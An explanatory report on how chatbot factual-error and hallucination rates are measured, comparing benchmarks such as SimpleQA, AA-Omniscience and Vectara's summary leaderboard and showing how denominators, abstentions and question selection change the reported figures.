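# How the factual error rates of chatbots are measured, and whether a rate found on one task holds for others

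## What counts as an error, and what the count is divided by

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers questions with text from a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of writing to predict which words come next. The text reads equally well whether it is true or false. For OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation. It gave three different titles, all wrong, and then three wrong dates for his birthday.

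Chatbots' factual errors are usually called hallucinations, and AI companies, academics and news organisations publish figures for how often they happen. Most of these figures come from one of four methods. Testers ask a model short questions with known answers; have it summarise a document and check the summary against it; split long answers into single claims and check each one; or ask subject experts to mark the replies of public chatbots.

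The results differ widely, even for one product. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with GPT-5, reports that the "thinking" version of the model, without web access, gave wrong answers to 40% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A chart in the same document, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that 4.5% of that model's factual claims contained an error when it answered typical ChatGPT prompts. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports that Vectara, a company that runs a leaderboard for summaries, measured a rate of 1.4% for GPT-5 when it summarized text supplied to it. All three numbers can be right because they count different things, in different circumstances, and divide by different totals.

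### False statements and unsupported statements

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *FaithBench*, a collection of summaries marked by human experts, that "hallucinating" has two meanings for language models. The text may conflict with what is known about the world, or it may depart from a passage the model was supposed to follow. In this report, a *factual error* is a false statement in an answer, and an *unfaithful statement* is a statement that the supplied source does not support, whether or not it is true.

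Faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy can each occur without the other. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates every combination with a news item about Taylor Swift. The item says her attendance at her boyfriend Travis Kelce's games raised American football's viewing figures, and it gives the title of the year's best-selling vinyl record as *1988 (Taylor's Version)* instead of *1989*.

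| | True of the world | False about the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | Her album topped vinyl sales | Her album *1988* topped vinyl sales |
| **The source does not support it** | Her album *1989* topped vinyl sales | Kelce plays for the Cincinnati Bearcats |

If a news item wrongly gives Swift's birth year as *1988* and a model silently corrects it to *1989*, the summary is more accurate than the item but not faithful to it. A summary that repeats *1988* counts as faithful, even though it misinforms readers. The two standards can also disagree about added facts. If the summary mentioned that Swift was born in Pennsylvania, which the item doesn't say, the statement would be unsupported when checked against the source but correct when checked against the world.

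Whether to count true additions as errors is partly a matter of taste, and the choice changes the error rate a good deal. Bao and colleagues had annotators label each suspect passage in a summary as "unwanted", "questionable" (people may reasonably disagree) or "benign" (unsupported by the source, but backed by common knowledge or logic, so that a reader would accept it). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, 49% of summaries contained something unwanted. The share rises to 62% if questionable passages also count, and to 84% if benign ones do too. The model ranks fourth of ten when only unwanted passages count and ties for seventh when all three kinds do. These percentages can't be applied to ordinary summaries, because the researchers picked examples on which automatic detectors disagreed.

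Research papers also often use the terms *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucination, but they define them inconsistently. For Bao and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the passage, while an extrinsic one is neither supported by the passage nor factual. In *HalluLens*, a set of tests from Meta, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call a hallucination intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input or unsupported by it, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. An invented detail in a summary is therefore extrinsic under Bao and colleagues' definition but fits the *HalluLens* description of intrinsic.

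Bang and colleagues also distinguish both types of hallucination from factual error. A model whose training data end in September 2023 might name Tokyo when asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. That is a factual error, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it isn't a hallucination on their definition, because the answer agrees with what the model learned. A model that answers "Paris" when the supplied document puts the 2024 Games on Mars has hallucinated, even though its answer is true. They make the distinction because the remedies differ. Training a model to decline when unsure reduces invention but adds no knowledge, whereas giving it up-to-date documents does add knowledge. However, outsiders can seldom inspect training data, so the HalluLens tests use Wikipedia as a stand-in and assume that every model has learned from it. The Tokyo answer also misinforms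 the user whether or not it is classed as a hallucination. It would count as one under OpenAI's 2025 definition, which covers plausible but false statements.

### Where the answer comes from

The model answers a *closed-book* question using only what it learned in training. In a *grounded* task, such as summarising a contract, the model must rely on a text it is given. In *retrieval*, software fetches documents, often from the web, for the model to use in its answer. This can lead to a factual error if the search returns a bad or outdated page, or if the model misreads a good one.

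*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models in all of these settings. Claude 4.5 Opus reached 31% accuracy on closed-book questions, 62% on grounded answers and 73% with a search tool. GPT-5 reached 56%, 70% and 78%. The closed-book scores are lower partly because that set kept only questions that a group of open-source models had found hard. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer.

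The chatbot that the public uses is a system built around one or more models, and the name "GPT-5" covered several such systems with different chances of being wrong. In ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5, software called a router sent each message to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length, and smaller versions took over when a user hit a usage limit. Browsing was on by default in ChatGPT, but many requests through the API, the channel that programmers use, involved no browsing.

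Test settings can also affect the measured error rate. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published the model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort. It noted that output in its test environment could differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the tools and system prompts (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message) were different. A month earlier, in a document on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, to match the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the highest. Whether a factual-error test is treated as a safety test or a capability test therefore affects how well its result reflects everyday replies.

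Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra launch announcement and found that the model's reported hallucination rate had changed twice. It was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% about three hours later, and 4.2% again by the following evening. OpenAI attributed variation of a few percentage points to the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the particular run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card omitted the number of test items. That number matters for a rate this low, because the 95% margin of sampling error around 4.2% is about 1.8 points either way with 500 items and about 0.6 with 5,000.

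### Claims, answers, documents and conversations

A chatbot's error rate depends on whether errors are counted by claim, reply or conversation. Suppose a chatbot gives five replies in one conversation, each containing ten factual claims, and one of the fifty claims is false. If one false claim makes the whole reply or conversation count as wrong, the error rate is 2% by claim, 20% by reply and 100% by conversation.

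OpenAI's chart for GPT-5 gives two of these counts for the same prompts:

| Model | Claims with an error | Replies with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 main (the fast model) | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

o3 has a slightly lower error rate than GPT-4o per claim but a higher one per reply. The columns also define errors differently, since the claim column includes minor mistakes and the reply column includes only major ones. If the reply column included minor mistakes too, its figures would be higher, because a typical reply contained six or more claims, any of which could be wrong.

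A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used a stricter rule, defining the "response-level hallucination rate" as the share of replies with any error. The test also used conversations that users had already flagged as containing factual errors, and OpenAI warned that the results should not be read as rates in actual use. That rate and the 4.8% for GPT-5 therefore come from different rules and very different sets of prompts.

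In tests of summaries, the unit is commonly the whole summary. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label among its marked passages, so a summary with one wrong date counts the same as one that is mostly invented. When the unit is the claim, there are two ways to average. If one answer has two claims, one of them false, and another has eighteen claims, all true, then pooling the claims gives an error rate of 1 in 20, or 5%, while averaging the two answers' rates (50% and 0%) gives 25%. Bang and colleagues average by prompt in their test of long answers, which gives each claim in a short answer more weight.

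### One hundred questions, three rates

Abstentions, replies in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know, complicate the error rate on even the simplest test. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 70 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 10. Dividing the 20 wrong answers by all 100 questions gives an error rate of 20%, while dividing them by the 90 questions it answered gives about 22%.

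OpenAI's 2025 article on hallucination divides wrong answers by all questions and calls the result the error rate, "i.e., rate of hallucination". Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by the questions the model attempted. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, divides them by the questions the model did not get right.

| Divided by | Calculation | Rate | Used by |
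|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20 ÷ (70 + 20 + 10) | 20% | OpenAI |
| Attempted questions | 20 ÷ (70 + 20) | 22% | Bang and colleagues |
| Questions not answered correctly | 20 ÷ (20 + 10) | 67% | Artificial Analysis |

The 20% is the share of all test questions that the model answered wrongly. The 22% is the share of its answers that were wrong, which is closer to the risk a reader faces when looking at a reply. The 67% is how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. This last rate can be high even for a very accurate model. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong, and never declined, would score 100%, while one that got nothing right, answered 50 questions wrongly and declined the other 50 would score 50%.

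Changing how often a model declines to answer changes all of these figures, even if its knowledge stays the same. If the developer adjusts the model so that it guesses at the ten questions it used to decline, and three guesses are right, accuracy rises from 70% to 73% and wrong answers rise from 20% to 27% of all questions. Anthropic has reported that, on closed-book questions, its Mythos 5.1 model abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and had a slightly lower net score.

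OpenAI's example, from SimpleQA, is more extreme. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older o4-mini was two points more accurate, with 24% correct, but it answered 75% wrongly and declined 1%. Its error rate is nearly three times as high over all questions (75% against 26%), but only 1.4 times as high over the questions each model attempted (76% against 54%).

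The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. In Bang and colleagues' short-question test, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B declined 83% of the questions and got 48% of its attempts wrong. GPT-4o declined 4% and got 45% of its attempts wrong, so it looks slightly better. But these figures imply that the Llama model answered about 8% of all questions wrongly, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. The Llama model also answered only 9% correctly, compared with 53%. Which model someone should prefer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so the choice can't be made from a single rate.

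Partly right answers also need a scoring rule. Artificial Analysis puts them in a separate class, which it includes in the denominator but does not count as hallucination. Bang and colleagues sort attempted answers into correct, incorrect and unverifiable, and count the unverifiable ones as hallucinated because every question in the test has an answer. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues check separately whether a reply covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts anything known. One reply about a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it described the artist's signature as white and inside the painting, when it was black and below it. GPT-5's error rate on this test could be reported as 35%, the share of replies that contained a contradiction, or as 56%, the share that either contained a contradiction or left out essential facts.

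### What fixes a published rate

Four choices lie behind any figure of this kind: the questions, the system, the marker and the denominator, including the unit of counting.

The questions may be typical of real use or deliberately hard, and they may not concern the outside world at all. Astra's 4.2% hallucination rate, for example, appears to count the model's false claims about itself. The same announcement describes Astra as three times less likely than its predecessor to misstate its own capabilities, and the predecessor's hallucination rate, 12.2%, is 2.9 times as high. The system is the model with its reasoning effort, tools and instructions.

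Increasingly, the marker that decides whether an answer is wrong is another model, called an automatic judge. On short answers with a reference to compare against, the judge that Bang and colleagues used was right about correctness 96% of the time. Claims from long replies are harder to judge. For the GPT-5 tests on ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI found that its judge and human checkers agreed on 75% of claims. The company inspected the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to catch real errors that people had missed, which supports using the judge but raises some doubt about human marking as a standard. Because the judge and the human checkers disagreed on one claim in four, an error rate of 4.5% depends heavily on which of them does the marking.

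The 1.4% for GPT-5 on supplied text and the 40% on SimpleQA come from measurements that differ in several of these choices. People nevertheless use a rate from one task as evidence about another, most often by treating a low error rate on summaries as a sign of how accurate a chatbot is in general. That inference requires the rate, or at least the ranking of models, to hold when the questions, the system, the marker and the denominator change. Only measurements on more than one task can show how far it does.

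## Short questions with one known answer

The most direct way to measure factual error is to ask a model short closed-book questions whose answers the tester already knows, such as who won a certain prize in 2010. Each reply contains one fact, so marking is easy and fairly reliable. Choosing the questions is harder, because the error rate depends on them at least as much as on the model.

### How testers build a closed-book test

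OpenAI released the SimpleQA test in late 2024. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how human annotators wrote its 4,326 questions. Every question had to have a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so the annotator had to ask "which city" or "which company". The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season.

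The first annotator gave a web page that supported the answer. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first one's answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if their answers disagreed or their sources all came from one website.

Some faulty questions remained in SimpleQA. When a third annotator answered 1,000 of the finished questions, 56 answers did not match the reference. The automatic judge was wrong in 15 of those cases and the annotator in 13. The other 28 mismatches came from faults in the questions themselves. For example, one question was about the exhibition where John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown, which took place in two different years. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. This matters little for a model that gets 40% of the questions wrong, but a great deal for one that gets 4% wrong.

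The tester then sends the questions to the model with its tools switched off. The wording of the prompt can encourage the model to guess or to decline. In its closed-book test, AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. People using a chatbot rarely say this, so the same model may decline less often in ordinary use.

An automatic judge compares each reply with the reference answer. SimpleQA has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that says Virgil van Dijk scored is incorrect, even if it also names Weghorst and expresses some doubt about van Dijk. Replies that say "I don't know" or suggest looking it up online count as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300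 graded replies and disagreed with the judge about two.

### Questions that models had already failed

The best-known early test of this type is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. Its 817 questions invite popular misconceptions, for example about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. For about half of the set, the researchers tried draft questions on GPT-3, which was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and discarded most of those it answered correctly. They used what they had learned to write the rest.

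For each question, SimpleQA's annotators similarly looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and dropped the question unless at least one answer was wrong.

Keeping only the questions that at least one model gets wrong raises the measured error rate, even though the models themselves haven't changed. Suppose four models each get 10% of a large pool of questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent. At least one model will be wrong on about 34% of the questions (1 − 0.9⁴). If the tester keeps only those questions, each model's error rate on the finished test is 0.10 ÷ 0.34, or about 29%. If the models all fail on the same questions, each model's error rate is 100%.

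GPT-4o answered 61% of SimpleQA's questions incorrectly in 2024. Neither that figure nor the error rates on TruthfulQA were estimates of how often a chatbot misinformed its users. SimpleQA's questions were hard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well as for OpenAI's models, even though Claude was not used to select them. It answered 29% correctly and 36% incorrectly, and did not attempt the other 35%.

Cheng and colleagues built the closed-book part of the FACTS Leaderboard from questions that reflect what many users want to know. They then kept only the hard ones, so the error rate doesn't represent everyday use even though the topics are realistic.

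Testers do this because they can't rank models on a test where every model scores 98%. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) notes that today's models have saturated TruthfulQA in this way.

### SimpleQA Verified and PersonQA

Haas and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. The original was repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. A third of the answers were dates, so a model that was bad at dates would look bad at facts in general. Some reference answers were wrong or conflicted with reputable sources. The researchers removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and answer types, and rechecked the answers. They also dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content.

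They changed the marking of numbers too. Asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, one model said 8,333. The reference answer was 8,282, so the old judge marked the reply wrong. The new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. (The score is an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.)

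Cleaning up the test had made it easier, so the researchers discarded 73 questions that a group of leading models had all answered correctly. Gemini's score fell back to 55.6. The corrected test compares models more fairly than the original, but its error rates are no closer to those of everyday use.

The results below are from 2025, and the share of wrong answers follows from the published accuracy and attempt rates.

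| Model, without tools | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% |

Claude Opus 4 was right on 54% of the questions it answered, the same share as GPT-5. It gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 because it attempted only about a third of the questions.

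Models with search tools answer nearly every question on SimpleQA Verified correctly. A score measured without search is therefore a very weak guide to the accuracy of a product that searches the web, such as Google's AI Overviews, which testers have also evaluated with SimpleQA.

PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test that asks about people, using publicly available facts. In the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, from April 2025, OpenAI reported two figures for each model:

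| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (the older model) | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

o3 was right more often than o1 but also hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. If both rates are shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a hallucinated answer to 37% of them, compared with 8% for o3. Later headlines about newer models hallucinating more mostly left out the rise in accuracy.

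### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) covers professional knowledge instead of trivia. Its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Software built on GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For instance, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many answers, so the software narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard. They intended that only experts would be able to answer it.

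The automatic judge grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the grade is not attempted. Grading can be strict. When the answer is version 1.5.0 of the NumPy software library, "1.5" is graded incorrect.

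Artificial Analysis calculates three figures from these grades:

- Accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Readers easily mistake the hallucination rate for the share of answers that are wrong. In April 2026, BB.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) called GPT-5.5's rate of 86% "shockingly high". The model had answered 57% of the questions correctly at its highest reasoning setting, so the 86% applies only to the other 43%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions that it answered wrongly:

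0.86 × 43% = 37%

The net score confirms this. GPT-5.5's was 20, which is 57 minus 37.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% and a net score of 26, which together imply that it answered about 46% of the questions correctly and 20% wrongly. GPT-5.5 was therefore right more often, but also wrong nearly twice as often.

The scores rose quickly over the following months. The table combines the results of Jackson and colleagues with three sets from Artificial Analysis: those on its *AA-Omniscience* page in April 2026, those on the same page in September, and those on its current leaderboard.

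| Date | Highest accuracy | Highest net score | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| December 2026 (version 1.1) | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, 4% |

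At launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer its difficult questions correctly. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 gives more than six correct answers for each wrong one. Its accuracy is 79% and its net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) is 67, so it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is about 57% (12 ÷ 21) because that rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

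The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and declines 90. If it then learns the answers to 50 of the questions it declined, it still gives 120 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate rises from 57% (120 ÷ 210) to 75% (120 ÷ 160).

The two Gemini 4 models have a hallucination rate of 4%, so they answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever their accuracy. Neither is among the top three for accuracy. Someone who can easily look up a missing answer may prefer one of them to Fable 5.2, but someone who needs as many answers as possible and will check them may not.

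### Small models that decline almost everything

MiniCPM5-1B, which had the lowest hallucination rate in September, is a tiny model with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Another small model, LFM3-1.7B, came third in December with a rate of 8%. Models of this size can't store much specialist knowledge, but they can score well by declining to answer. A model that gets 50 of 1,000 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 940, has a hallucination rate of 1% (10 ÷ 950), though it is almost useless for answering questions.

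The net score only partly solves this problem. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in the first results. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point out that no real model came close to declining everything, since every one attempted at least 42% of the questions. They suggest that a smaller penalty for wrong answers would help. With a half-point penalty, a model that answered everything and got half of it right would score 25 instead of zero, and so would rank above one that declined everything.

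### Differences between subjects

The best model also depends on the subject. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Even on the same kind of test, the overall leader was a better choice for a lawyer than for a doctor.

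These results can be used to compare models within a subject, but they don't show whether models know more about law than medicine, since the questions in one subject may be harder. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the rates may not hold for other languages and places.

### Why version 1.1 lowered scores

Most models scored lower after Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of its test in October 2026, although the models had not changed. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company halved the test to 3,000 questions. It removed questions that models had largely mastered and the 600 it had published earlier, added new questions, and corrected faulty ones.

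Removing easy questions lowers accuracy automatically. Suppose a model gets 4,000 of 6,000 questions right and 1,000 wrong, and declines 1,000. The tester then removes 2,000 questions that it got right:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Accuracy | 67% | 50% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 17% | 25% |
| Net score | 50 | 25 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |

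The hallucination rate stays the same because correct answers were never part of it. The other figures all get worse.

Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across the two versions, so the 12-point difference between Claude Fable 5.2's 79% on the new questions and Fable 5.1's 67% on the old ones doesn't show how much the model improved. The later model probably did improve, since most models scored lower on the new questions.

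Changes to the grading also affect scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores after making the grading more robust in a group of updated tests that included AA-Omniscience.

Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions, and developers could train their models on them, but this seems to have inflated scores only slightly. When version 1.1 came out, the net scores of the 86 models tested differed by an average of only 0.2 points between the public and private questions.

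### Does marking teach models to guess?

The way testers mark answers may also influence how models behave, as Adam Tauman Kalai and three co-authors argue in OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The student should always guess, and so should a model whose developer wants a high score.

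If *p* is the probability that the model's best guess is right, guessing earns *p* points on average and declining earns zero, so guessing is never worse. A model that guesses at random on 365 questions about strangers' birthdays will get about one right and 364 wrong, but it will still rank above a model that declines every question.

Kalai and colleagues propose that testers subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. They would add an instruction to answer only when more than *t* confident, and set the penalty for a mistake at *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering is then:

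*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A model that is 60% sure of an answer should therefore give it under some rules and decline under others:

| Required confidence (*t*) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

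(The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula makes it 3.)

AA-Omniscience's net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to the 50% row. Its prompt includes an instruction to decline rather than give a wrong answer, but doesn't specify how sure the model should be before answering.

A score designed to account for abstention can still reward guessing. Wei and colleagues credit Kalai with spotting this in SimpleQA's F-score. Suppose a model attempts 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 320 right, for an F-score of 40%. If it then guesses on 100 more and gets 30 right, its F-score rises to 41.2%, even though it has given 70 more wrong answers.

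Several hallucination benchmarks already penalise wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers care about most outnumber them. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They want those mainstream tests to penalise wrong answers too, because a few extra hallucination tests won't outweigh the rest. Artificial Analysis has since moved in this direction. Its main index of model intelligence now gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%.

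Another objection is that the penalty for a wrong answer is arbitrary, since the right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues accept that testers can't match every real use. They propose stating the confidence threshold in the question, so that even an arbitrary threshold is fair. A model that judges its own confidence well could then do well at any threshold.

A harder objection is that the paper reports no experiment showing that models hallucinate less when developers change the marking. Its calculation proves only that ordinary marking rewards guessing. Models that faced the same popular benchmarks also behaved very differently. In the first AA-Omniscience results, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and about 49% wrong, while Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and about 31% wrong. Marking may well push all developers towards guessing, but it can't explain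 why some models guess so much more than others.

### Facts that appear once in training

Guessing produces errors only when a model hasn't learned the answer. The other half of the paper explains why a model will always have such gaps after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate a huge collection of text. The model at the end of this stage is called a base model.

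Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from other information, so a model can learn them only by reading them. The number of birthdays that appear just once in the training text gives a clue to how many are missing from it, an idea that comes from Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a sample are about people whose birthday appears only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new.

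A base model imitates its training text, so it states birthdays about as often as that text does, even for people who don't appear in it. It will get nearly all of those people's birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

Their formal result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

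error rate ≥ *s* − 2 ÷ *W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. *W* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. *N* is the number of training examples. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text.

With *s* at 20% and δ at zero, the minimum error rate is about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion. The rule of thumb is therefore a good approximation only for very large amounts of training data.

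The proof uses the model as a true-or-false classifier. The model assigns a probability to every statement, and statements above a certain probability count as valid and the rest as errors. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, minus some correction terms. If nothing in the training data separates true birthdays from false ones, the classifier must do badly, so the model must also write false birthdays.

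Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion that this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate, but it would imitate its training text poorly, so δ would be large. Developers also train chatbots further after pretraining, which can change how often they decline to answer. OpenAI's measurements showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated before such training and less so afterwards. The bound therefore can't predict the error rate of a finished chatbot, and the 4% hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models don't contradict it.

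The theory also simplifies what a fact is. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the framework it builds on, published by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, a statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the body of documents that the training text comes from, whether or not it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia would then be hallucinating whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was right. The 2025 paper avoids part of this difficulty by assuming that the training text contains no errors. It argues that errors in real text should make models do worse, so the minimum would still hold.

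The result also assumes that people's questions resemble the training text in how often each subject comes up. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often in that text. Users will see far fewer errors than the share of facts that appear only once in it would suggest if they mostly ask about famous people, and far more if they ask about their neighbours.

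## Summaries checked against their source

Unlike a closed-book test, which measures what a model has learned, a summarisation test supplies the facts in a source document and measures whether the model can restate them without changing or adding anything. The tester doesn't need to know the truth about the subject, because the summary is checked only against the source. A hallucination in these tests is therefore a statement the source doesn't support, whether or not it is true.

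The best-known results come from Vectara, which sells retrieval software that answers questions from a company's own documents. It launched its leaderboard with the 2023 article *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, which describes the model's role as reading the retrieved text instead of supplying knowledge. The leaderboard measures how often models get the text they are given wrong.

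### How the leaderboard produces a rate

Vectara introduced a harder version of the leaderboard in late 2025. It works in three steps:

1. The tester sends the model an article and asks for a concise, factual summary of at most 20% of the article's length. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." A model that can't summarise the text should reply with a set sentence.
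2. An automatic judge called HHEM compares the summary with the article and gives it a score from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). Any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
3. The hallucination rate is the number of summaries that scored below 0.5, divided by the number of summaries the model wrote.

HHEM stands for Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, named after Simon Mark Hughes, who led its development. It is a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories instead of writing them. The first version had 184 million parameters, far fewer than the model behind a chatbot.

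Each summary gets a single verdict, so longer summaries are more likely to fail. If each claim independently has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 10 claims has about a 5% chance of containing an unsupported one (1 − 0.995¹⁰), and a summary with 40 claims has about an 18% chance.

Refusals don't count as hallucinations, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles. Suppose it would hallucinate in half of its summaries of 50 difficult articles and in 4% of its summaries of 950 easier ones. Its rate would be 6.3% (63 ÷ 1,000) if it summarised them all, but 4% (38 ÷ 950) if it refused the difficult ones. Vectara therefore publishes an answer rate next to each hallucination rate, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

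### The first leaderboard

The 2023 leaderboard used about 1,000 documents, many of them news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The median document had about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 or fewer (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*).

Of the eleven models, GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.0%, and Google's PaLM-Chat had the highest, at 27.2%. PaLM-Chat's summaries averaged 221 words, compared with 81 for GPT-4, and often contained information that wasn't in the source.

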